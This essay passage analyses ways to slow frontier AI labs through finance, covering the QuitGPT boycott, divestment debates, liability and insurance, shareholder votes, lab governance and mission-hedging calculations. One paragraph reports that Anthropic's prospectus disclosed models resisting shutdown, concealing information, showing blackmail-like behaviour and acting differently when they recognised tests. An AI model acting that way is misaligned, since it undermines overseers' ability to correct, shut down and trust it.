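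In a later exchange on LessWrong, Miller proposed that people who personally know AI developers should shun them, which he thought would work better than a customer boycott. Another commenter pointed out that far more people use the big technology companies' products than know an AI developer, and that changing browser is easier than dropping a friend. The commenter added that developers whose friends abandoned them could keep the friends who love technology. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would never give up Gmail or Windows. The commenter thought they might if most of the world believed that AI would cause human extinction, because demand would then be high enough to make the alternatives good.

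Shunning and boycotts can work only after a large change in public opinion, so the more practical question is whether a small campaign can help cause that change.

### The dispute of August 2026

Two people argued about divestment on LessWrong in August 2026. One thought its effect was "way too small to matter", because investors were rushing into AI and AI products were useful to so many people. They would have been sorry to see safety organisations spend time on divestment. The other replied that it is much easier to regulate an industry, or get its companies to sign an agreement, when it is unprofitable and unpopular.

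The second participant objected to people who warn that AI could kill everyone and then invest in it or promote it, and compared them to climate activists who hold a contest for the best steak grilled over coal. The participant was not asking safety organisations to concentrate on divestment.

The first participant accepted that profits and popularity make regulation harder, but thought one person's decision not to invest has very little effect on either. The second agreed that the effect was small, but still thought it wrong to add even slightly to a risk of extinction. This participant also thought that well-known critics of AI influence other people by what they buy and promote.

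In a related exchange, someone who planned to buy index funds argued that a company which gets money from one investor will raise less from others. The second participant thought instead that one person's investment encourages others to invest and helps the company borrow. Either can be true, depending on the company. A respected backer may attract others to a young lab that few investors understand, but nobody needed encouragement to buy shares in Anthropic's listing.

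The point about regulation is plausible, but it supports any campaign that makes AI unpopular, not divestment in particular. People who want a law can campaign for it directly. Divestment does give supporters a local demand to make. Students can press their own university to sell, and the decision makes news even if the sum is small. Making AI unprofitable is much harder than making it unpopular, given how fast the labs' revenue is growing.

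### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, provides some evidence from the AI industry. The campaign asked customers to leave, but it also aimed to influence investors. Its organisers took inspiration from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who argued that a fall in OpenAI's subscriptions could unsettle the stock market and so put pressure on President Trump. MediaPost quotes him as saying that even a small number of cancellations could noticeably reduce subscription growth.

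Dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which draws on MIT Technology Review. They objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to Trump's super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. They also objected to US immigration authorities using a ChatGPT-powered tool to screen job applicants.

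The boycott grew quickly around the start of March, when OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's negotiations with the department had just failed after it asked for guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The boycott campaign's own count rose from thousands to millions within a month. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*, Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) and KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) report that count at different stages.

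| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | More than 17,000 | Sign-ups on the campaign's website | Attack of the Fanboy |
| February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel, not independently verified | Dagens |
| 2 March | More than 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or took other action | Farrant |
| Early March | More than 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott | KTVU |

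Nobody knows how many of these people stopped using ChatGPT. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the counter seemed to count everyone who ticked at least one of several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription. Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026) found no confirmed figure for cancellations in February. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* nevertheless reported that 2.5 million users had already left.

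App data is better evidence of what people did. The Business Standard cites a TechCrunch report that Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app were 295 per cent above the usual number on one day. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers claimed a rise of almost 600 per cent. Neither figure shows how many people later reinstalled the app or had been paying for it.

Even the campaign's highest count, 2.5 million people, is fewer than three in every thousand ChatGPT users. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million. That is about 0.7 per cent of its yearly spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, enough to delay the company by less than two days. If only one in 20 had been paying, the loss would have been $30 million and the delay about two hours. People who left the free version may even have saved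 OpenAI money, since it no longer had to pay for their computing.

The historian Rutger Bregman thought the ChatGPT boycott could do much more, because investors were watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers. The forum post *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes his argument that OpenAI was spending three dollars for every one it earned and that its market share had fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in a year. The post suggests that a 5 per cent chance of harming or reforming OpenAI might justify some effective altruist funding, but that Open Philanthropy probably could not provide it because of its conflict of interest over Anthropic.

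Bregman was right that OpenAI depended on investors, but the boycott did not visibly discourage them. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round came in March, the same month the campaign claimed 2.5 million supporters.

Many of the customers who left OpenAI went to another frontier lab. The campaign suggested Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Moving customers from OpenAI to Anthropic might reduce risk if Anthropic is more careful, but it does not slow AI as a whole.

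QuitGPT may have had more effect on politics. Its organisers later started a campaign against Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. More than 50 groups have joined them in asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, according to Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*. Brockman and his wife had promised the super PAC $50 million. In October, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash.

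If the boycott contributed to that decision, that may have done more for AI regulation than the cancelled subscriptions did. But Brockman had many critics, and the report does not single out QuitGPT as the reason. The super PAC had already spent tens of millions of dollars and also had backing from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

If OpenAI goes public in 2027, campaigners could appeal to investors directly. QuitGPT released a new statement in June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

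### How a campaign can fail

A divestment campaign can attract many supporters without persuading any large investor. According to Ansar and colleagues, churches and public health bodies usually sell first, then universities and cities, and only later large pension funds. A campaign has stalled if its list of supporters keeps growing but they own few of the targeted shares. The total wealth of the institutions that sign up can hide this, because a pension fund with $100 billion may own only $2 billion of those shares. Organisers should count only the $2 billion, and only after the fund has sold the shares.

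Slow growth is a bigger problem for a divestment campaign against AI labs than it was for the one against tobacco. In about 30 years, the tobacco campaign persuaded fewer than a tenth of the funds that were likely candidates to divest. If the next few years matter most, as many people worried about AI believe, a campaign that grows at that speed will come too late.

A campaign can also become partisan. QuitGPT began with an attack on donations to Trump, and several of the best-known groups in its coalition, such as Indivisible and the climate group Sunrise, are on the left. This probably helped it recruit quickly, but it gives Republicans a reason to defend OpenAI. The warning signs would be only Democrats signing the pledge, or Republican voters who used to favour AI regulation turning against it. A campaign concerned only with catastrophic risk might avoid this, but it would lose supporters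 who mainly object to Trump.

A campaign can also drive away people inside the labs who share its concerns. Employees can warn the public about dangerous models and press their managers to be careful. Some may welcome outside pressure. Geo News, for example, mentions technology workers who wanted their companies to keep their distance from government bodies. But if campaigners treat everyone at a lab as evil, as Miller's proposal would encourage, the researchers who care most about outside opinion are likely to leave first, and their replacements may care less about safety. Organisers would see this happening if safety researchers resigned while the lab easily hired other staff, or if employees stopped speaking to critics. Campaigners would reduce this danger by criticising companies and their executives while staying on good terms with worried employees.

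## Changing what investors expect and what shareholders can demand

Divestment and boycotts require people to give something up. Most investors won't accept a lower return for the sake of safety, but they will avoid a company they expect to lose money on. Campaigners could therefore try to make frontier labs less profitable, or convince investors that AI is a worse investment than it looks. They could also ask investors to keep their shares and use their votes, which doesn't require accepting a lower return either.

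### Making it easier to change models

*Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with OpenAI's losses. Investors cover them because they expect OpenAI to eventually charge more for its models than the computing costs. According to the post, OpenAI could do this either if its models were better than anyone else's or if its customers found it too much trouble to switch. A business that has written its software around OpenAI's models may keep paying for them even when they are only adequate.

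The author wanted programmers to remove that trouble by writing free software libraries that let a business replace one lab's model with another's by changing very little code. Labs would then have to compete on price, their profits would shrink, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next training run. One such library, litellm, already existed. It had about 13,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub, while Django, which lets programmers change databases in a similar way, had about 80,000. The author therefore suggested publicising and improving litellm, and writing versions for other programming languages.

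Even a small effect on prices would cost the labs a lot. As noted earlier, Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving and winning customers. If competition cut its prices by 10 per cent and those costs stayed the same, it would keep 56 cents on usage that now brings in a dollar. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the cut would cost it $6.8 billion a year. No library could cause a cut that large by itself, but even a 0.01 per cent cut would cost Anthropic almost $7 million a year, which is more than the labs lose in the hypothetical $1 million campaign described earlier.

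The author admits the plan could speed up the commercial use of AI, but guesses the effect would be small. The effect could be larger, because customers use more of a product when its price falls. In the example above, Anthropic would earn back everything it lost if usage grew by only 18 per cent. It would then need about 18 per cent more computing power to serve its customers, so chipmakers would gain even if Anthropic did not.

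Easier switching also makes it more valuable to have the best model. Suppose a training run costs $6 billion and puts a lab ahead of its rivals for four months. New customers bring in an extra $1 billion of profit a month, and they stay for another eight months after the rivals catch up because switching is inconvenient. The lab earns $12 billion and the run pays for itself. If customers can leave at once, the lab earns only $4 billion and investors should refuse to fund the run. But if easy switching also doubles the number of customers who arrive while the lab is ahead, the lab earns $8 billion and the run is profitable again. The lab then has to start its next run quickly, because its customers will leave as soon as a rival does better.

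Anthropic's customers already seem to switch providers fairly freely. Many large customers have no long-term contracts, according to NDTV Profit. About 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by cloud companies that also sell competing models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi thinks Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter because its models had fallen behind in practical quality. Investors knew all this and still bought the shares. The proposal would probably have been more useful in the first years after ChatGPT, when OpenAI had fewer strong rivals.

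### Liability and insurance

Governments could also lower expected profits by making labs pay for the harm they cause. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a lab would have to pay $300 billion for such an attack, and the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, the expected cost is $3 billion a year. Investors who require a 10 per cent return would value the lab about $30 billion lower, which is 2 per cent of Anthropic's value at its listing.

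A law could go further and require labs to buy insurance. A lab would pay at least $3 billion every year, whether or not anything went wrong. That is about 7.5 per cent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending, and would delay Anthropic by about 16 days if it had no other money to draw on. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careful labs less. This is an advantage over a funding boycott, which tends to take money from careful labs first.

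Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, and no one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion a year.

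Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI labs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. A law that required labs to buy insurance nobody sells would amount to a ban. If the government sold the insurance instead and charged too little, investors would have no more reason to worry than before.

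Large payouts don't necessarily deter investors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. The maximum payment is about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for the year. A month later, its shares were heading for their best month in more than a decade because traders were excited about its new AI assistant.

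### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Monday 14 September was the first day of stock trading after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had already said they agreed with him. Many investors expected slower development to mean fewer orders for chips and data centres. Shares in SoftBank and chip companies fell sharply, as described earlier, and Nvidia fell by as much as 4.3 per cent, according to Mint's *US market crash*.

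Some companies gained, including the business software company ServiceNow, which rose 7.4 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips*. Investors had feared that AI would replace its products, and a slowdown would give it more time. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also rose, although Meta had fallen in early trading. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. The belief that AI will slow down can therefore make chipmakers less valuable and their customers more valuable, including two that train frontier models.

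The fall did not last. The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September. By the end of the following week it had gained $3 trillion from its low. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reported that Intel's shares reached their highest level in more than two months on 17 September. Bank of America had told clients to ignore the "noise". It expected AI companies to regulate themselves and thought their capital spending could triple to $3 trillion by 2030.

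Interest rates make it hard to say how much of either movement came from the debate about AI. Markets expected the US Federal Reserve to raise rates that week, which it did on 16 September, and bond yields fell slightly the next day.

A longer fall could have affected the labs through their lenders. The Straits Times reported that Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, had asked who would pay for the leases and debts if the AI race slowed. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell by more than 9 per cent. But lenders still financed Anthropic's Broadcom chips in October, and Anthropic's listing went ahead in November. Amazon's third-quarter capital spending was nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates. Its shares fell 7 per cent on that news, but Amazon had already decided to spend the money.

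OpenAI is the one lab that may have ended up with less money. In an interview published two days before the sell-off, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it needed to concentrate on safety. Investors had not refused to buy the shares. But OpenAI's private round in November raised half the maximum it had sought, at a valuation about 11 per cent below its original target. The other $15 billion would have covered about four months of its losses. Fear of a slowdown may have made investors more cautious, but OpenAI's losses and higher interest rates are also good explanations.

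Campaigners would struggle to repeat even the brief fall in prices. It took the heads of three leading AI companies to cause it, and investors changed their minds within days.

### Why warnings of catastrophe don't put investors off

Anthropic's own warnings did not deter buyers either, and demand for its shares stayed high. The company disclosed in its prospectus that models had tried to resist being shut down, concealed information and shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. Some behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. The company also warned that its safeguards might fail.

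thezvi thinks the prospectus played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. A blunter document might have put more people off. But Amodei's essay had been in the news around the world two months earlier, so few large investors can have been unaware of the argument.

People who believe the warnings can still have good financial reasons to buy. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi points out that if the company kills everyone, the two perform identically. The same is true of any two investments. If q is the probability that AI destroys everything, an investor compares

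(1 − q) × value of AI shares if people survive

with

(1 − q) × value of other investments if people survive.

Raising q from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the value of both investments by the same proportion, so the better one remains better. Such an investor has more reason to support a law against dangerous AI, but no more reason to sell.

A smaller disaster or a strict law could ruin one lab and leave other investments unharmed. Investors who expect either have a selfish reason to avoid the lab. Campaigners trying to persuade investors should therefore talk more about lawsuits and regulation than about extinction. This will only persuade investors if governments look likely to act. In September, neither President Trump nor Bank of America's analysts gave them much reason to expect that.

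### Proposals at annual meetings

Investor engagement means keeping shares and using votes, proposals and private pressure to change what a company does. A diversified investor may gain from a more cautious lab. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, of which $2 billion is in one lab. Releasing a model early would raise the lab's value by 5 per cent, which is worth $100 million to the fund. But the release carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that cuts the value of everything else the fund owns by 20 per cent, an expected loss of $196 million. The fund therefore does better if the lab waits, whereas a founder whose whole fortune is in the lab would gain on average from the early release, even if the disaster would make the lab worthless.

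Shareholders in American companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so managers can ignore them even if a majority votes in favour. SOC Investment Group, a Washington organisation that presses companies on labour rights and corporate governance, has filed proposals on AI for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*.

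The proposals are about money. SOC Investment Group (2026) asks Amazon to report the return on its data centres, its own models and its investments in AI labs, and how much revenue it needs to match its returns of the past ten years. SOC points out that Amazon's yearly capital spending has grown from $4.6 billion in 2015 to about $220 billion. In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42 billion.

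Such a report could slow AI if it showed that the spending was wasteful, because shareholders would press Amazon to build less, but good returns would give them reason to want more data centres. SOC also advised pension funds to be cautious about buying shares in Anthropic, and urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the company's listing, which went ahead the following month.

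Earlier AI proposals won a minority of votes. A December 2023 proposal at Microsoft about false information produced by AI received 21 per cent, according to Fortune (2024). A 2025 proposal at Alphabet about how the company checks its effects on human rights received 4.5 per cent of all votes and an estimated 11.9 per cent of votes from independent shareholders, according to CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech*.

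In 2026 more than 40 investors backed another proposal at Alphabet, about governments using its AI and cloud services for surveillance. They managed $1.15 trillion but held only $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or about one share in 2,000. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, then said it would vote for the proposal against management's wishes, according to Fortune (2026). The fund was a much more influential supporter, but the campaign sought disclosure rather than slower development.

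*Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that the biggest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals. Amazon said that a 2026 proposal about AI's energy use received less support than a similar one the year before, according to *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (Exame, 2026). Kelly Poole of As You Sow, the non-profit behind that proposal, said the percentage mattered less than giving investors a chance to show concern.

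Shareholders may soon lose that chance. In November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). Grogan-Fenn's *Resolution Rejections* (2026) reports that by February Amazon was set to exclude at least seven proposals, including one on AI. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule that requires companies to include shareholders' proposals in their voting papers. It argues that the rule exceeds its legal powers, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*.

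If the SEC rescinds its shareholder proposal rule, shareholders would have to print and distribute their own proxy materials unless state law or a company's own rules let them include proposals in the company's, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The company could also vote against a proposal on behalf of anyone who returned its proxy form without ticking a box to forbid this. Some shareholders are asking companies to keep the right voluntarily. Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, which has filed a similar proposal at Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

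### Who can outvote whom

At some companies, outside shareholders would lose a vote even if they all agreed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares with extra votes, and Meta has a similar arrangement. In the 2025 vote at Alphabet, the proposal won 11.9 per cent of independent shareholders' votes but 4.5 per cent of all votes. As a rough estimate, if insiders all voted against it and this explains the whole gap, independent shareholders cast only about 38 per cent of the votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no shares with extra votes, so a united group of large fund managers could win a vote there.

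Anthropic's founders have even firmer control. The company has five kinds of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| F | The seven founders, through one share in a jointly owned company | 50.1% of votes on most matters, including some board seats |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| A | The public, and the founders and staff personally | One vote a share, 49.9% of votes on most matters in total |
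| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their joint 50.1 per cent of the votes, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through personal shares, which brings the founders' total to about 61 per cent.

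The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors. They cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but they can elect directors who might. The trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. thezvi expects the trustees to govern the company well but does not see the trust as a safety body.

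Critics have long doubted the trust's independence. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written when Anthropic had published few details about the trust, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. Abolishing it now takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Any one founder can therefore stop outside investors from abolishing it.

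Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the founders and employees could still join forces against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees held an estimated $232 billion between them. If a delay cut the share price by 10 per cent, each founder would lose about $2 billion and the employees about $23 billion.

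Public shareholders will gain little power when the founders leave. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears. The trust would still choose most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also start to serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would face election each year.

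OpenAI has a similar structure, in which a non-profit with a public mission controls the company. But investors may be able to change that structure by refusing to invest. An expert quoted by Fortune said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask state attorneys general to modify its October 2025 agreement with them. People who try to deprive OpenAI of capital therefore risk weakening the non-profit, because the company might offer more control to attract investors who care only about profit.

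### Influence without votes

A participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed in 2024 to study how much power investors have over frontier labs. The research agenda, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, questions the common view that investors force labs to race. Investors favour profitable companies in the long run but often fail to stop them from making terrible decisions in the short run, as happened with FTX. The participant thought labs might have freed themselves from their investors' influence. If so, warning investors about the dangers of AI would do little, and laws that change the labs' financial incentives might not work as expected.

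One reply advised the author to focus on informal power, using OpenAI in November 2023 as a case study. The board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no formal way to overrule them. Five days later Altman was back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him was still on the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares.

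Microsoft's strongest threat was to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products in-house. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money, and later investors would look at how it had treated earlier ones. The commenter still concluded that talent, and people's fascination with creating something godlike, might be even more powerful than capital.

Another commenter wanted more than half of the project to go into economic research on investors' incentives, such as how investors deal with managers who know more than they do. The author replied that people in AI safety already knew the basic models, and that the open question was whether those models applied to the labs. The events of 2023 suggest that they do when investors and staff want the same thing, as both wanted OpenAI to carry on and its shares to keep their value. An investor who asked a lab to delay a profitable model could expect much less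 help from the staff.

Persuading Anthropic's public shareholders would therefore change very little, because four founders can decide most votes and the trust chooses most of the board. Google and Amazon have no general vote, but they have the most influence among outside investors because Anthropic will need more computing from them. At Alphabet and Meta, a campaign would have to persuade the founders. At Amazon and Microsoft, it could try to persuade BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose votes could turn minority support into a majority that managers would be embarrassed to ignore.

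OpenAI's main funders have the best chance of changing a frontier lab's decisions, because OpenAI still depends on outside money and SoftBank and Nvidia have supplied much of it. They could make their next investment conditional on outside safety tests or on a rule for when to pause training. But both have strong reasons not to set such conditions. SoftBank's shares fell sharply when investors feared a slowdown, and Nvidia sells the chips that labs need to move faster.

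## What divesting costs an altruistic investor

Investors who worry about AI could instead keep their AI shares and give the profits to safety work. If they sell, the donations they can no longer make count towards C, the cost of the strategy.

### Why a donor might want AI shares

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that the donor has more money when money does the most good. For AI risk, the donor would own shares that rise when AI advances faster than people expected.

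Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and $1 million in AI shares would become $2 million if progress is fast and $500,000 if it is slow, while the same amount in other shares would become $1.25 million either way. The average return is the same, but if a dollar of safety funding does twice as much good when progress is fast, donating the proceeds of the AI shares does 20 per cent more good on average.

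However, fast progress may leave safety groups too little time to hire people and finish their research. If a donated dollar then does only half as much good as it would with slow progress, the AI shares do 20 per cent less good than the other shares. The one-half figure is largely a guess, because nobody has measured how the value of a donation changes with the speed of AI progress.

For the hedge to work, AI shares also have to rise when AI speeds up, and donors have to be able to sell them in time. Which shares they choose matters too. In the sell-off of 14 September 2026, when AI seemed likely to slow, chip shares fell, as a hedger would want, but Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet rose.

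### Dickens's model

In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, published a model on the Effective Altruism Forum to test whether philanthropists should mission-hedge AI progress. In the model, a donor sells a small part of an existing holding, such as stock in a single company, and puts the money into either AI shares or a diversified portfolio. He modeled small changes because donors often cannot sell large holdings quickly.

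He assumed that the value of an extra dollar of safety funding rises in proportion to AI progress. Each dollar might pay for a crucial idea, but if advanced AI is still many years away, somebody else would probably find the same idea in time, so the dollar makes less difference.

In his main calculations, AI shares return 7 per cent a year, the same as the US stock market, with a volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly change in value) of 25 per cent. The diversified portfolio is either a global mix of shares and bonds, with a return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 9 per cent, or a "factor portfolio" of cheap shares and shares that have recently risen, with a return of 9 per cent and a volatility of 13 per cent.

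Borrowing gives the diversified portfolios their advantage. A donor who borrows at 2 per cent can buy 25/9, or about 2.8, times as much of the global portfolio, which makes it as volatile as AI shares. The expected return is then

2% + (25/9) × (5% − 2%) ≈ 10.3%,

compared with 7 per cent for AI shares. The same sum gives 15.5 per cent for the factor portfolio. These returns do not settle the matter, because the full model also counts how each investment moves with AI progress and with the rest of the donor's money.

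Dickens had no direct measure of how much AI progress varies from year to year, so he tried three substitutes. Volatility was 18 to 20 per cent for the revenue of US industries, about 15 per cent for improvement on AI benchmarks, and 4 to 9 per cent for forecasts of when general AI would arrive. Mission hedging always did worse than the factor portfolio, and whether it did better than the global portfolio depended on how closely AI shares followed AI progress.

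| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the global portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is high enough |

The correlations he found were mostly lower than this. Between 1973 and 2013, the average correlation between an industry's share returns and its revenue was 0.21. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. He thought a carefully chosen set of shares might reach 0.5 at most. He gave a 70 per cent probability that safety donors should not mission-hedge with their next dollar.

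The result depends heavily on whether AI shares beat the market. Even with a volatility of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.2, they need to beat it by only one percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global portfolio, but by ten points to be a better choice than the factor portfolio.

The result also depends on whether donors can borrow, and at what rate. Dickens thought that donors who cannot borrow should probably hedge. If borrowing costs 4 per cent and the global portfolio still returns 5, the calculation above gives a return of 6.8 per cent, slightly less than that of AI shares.

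Dickens considered the value he put on donations a weak point. He also tried a version in which a donor's money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and in that version hedging did worse than not hedging with every reasonable set of inputs.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business, and few listed companies worked only on AI. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company was worth $380 billion in February 2026, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. AI advanced quickly in those months, so early shareholders made large gains when a mission hedger would have wanted them.

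The shares have been a poor hedge since then. They fell from $111.50 at the opening on 19 November to $82.78 on 24 November, during a wider fall in technology shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. That month METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, NPR reported. A donor who bought at the opening therefore lost about a quarter of the money while Anthropic's AI was improving faster. A few days of trading is weak evidence about the long run, but a donor may have to sell during such a fall.

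### What one must believe to sell

Suppose an investor has $1 million in AI shares, expects them to earn 3 percentage points a year more than other shares, and donates the extra return to safety work. Moving the money into other shares cuts those donations by $30,000 a year. If other investors replace 99 per cent of the money, the middle estimate for existing shares, the labs lose $10,000 once. If a loss of $1 billion delays AI by a day, a loss of $10,000 delays it by less than a second.

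Let k be the good done by taking a dollar from the labs, divided by the good done by giving a dollar to safety work. Selling is better if

k > extra yearly return × years of donations ÷ (1 − replacement share).

| Replacement share | One-off loss to the labs | k needed, one year of donations | k needed, ten years of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.96% | $400 | 75 | 750 |
| 99% | $10,000 | 3 | 30 |
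| 85% | $150,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

On the middle estimate, an investor who expects ten years of donations to matter should sell only if a dollar taken from the labs does more than 30 times as much good as a dollar given to safety work. For someone who expects dangerous AI within three years, the ratio would need to be above 9, because later donations would come too late. People who think safety work achieves almost nothing could believe the ratio exceeds either threshold. Those who think a funding cut would mainly help a reckless rival should keep their shares, because they expect taking money from the labs to do harm, which makes the ratio negative.

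The required ratio, k, is lower for an investor asked to put new money into a young lab. If all the safety-minded investors refuse together, other investors replace 75 per cent of their money, and the extra return is again 3 points a year, k has to be only 1.2 over ten years. But early Anthropic shares earned far more than 3 extra points a year, and Tallinn, who planned to give his profits to safety work, expected that other investors would have replaced all his money if he had not invested.

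If the investor instead expects no extra return from AI shares, because their prices already reflect the growth that everyone foresees, selling does not reduce how much they can donate. The labs still lose $10,000, so selling is better for any k above zero.

A mission hedger would still give something up. If donations become more valuable in proportion to AI progress, the benefit of the hedge is roughly

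correlation × volatility of AI shares × volatility of AI progress.

With a correlation of 0.3 and volatilities of 25 and 15 per cent, this is about 1.1 percentage points a year, or $11,000 on $1 million. With a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 10 per cent for AI progress, it is $5,000. In the first case, k has to be above 11 over ten years. But if Dickens is right that a diversified portfolio with some borrowing does better, selling AI shares would increase donations and also cost the labs a little.

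The investor could also sell the shares and donate the $1 million now. If AI shares return 10 per cent a year, waiting a year makes sense only if a dollar donated then will do at least 91 per cent as much good as one donated today. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, expected it to do less. He reasoned that if Anthropic's staff were about to give charities a great deal of money, his own donations would do more good before that money arrived.

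### The call to divest

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that a crash in AI shares could harm AI safety, partly because so many AI safety donors owned them. About half of his own shareholdings were in AI companies, especially chipmakers. One commenter called for divestment, comparing these donors to climate donors who invest in oil.

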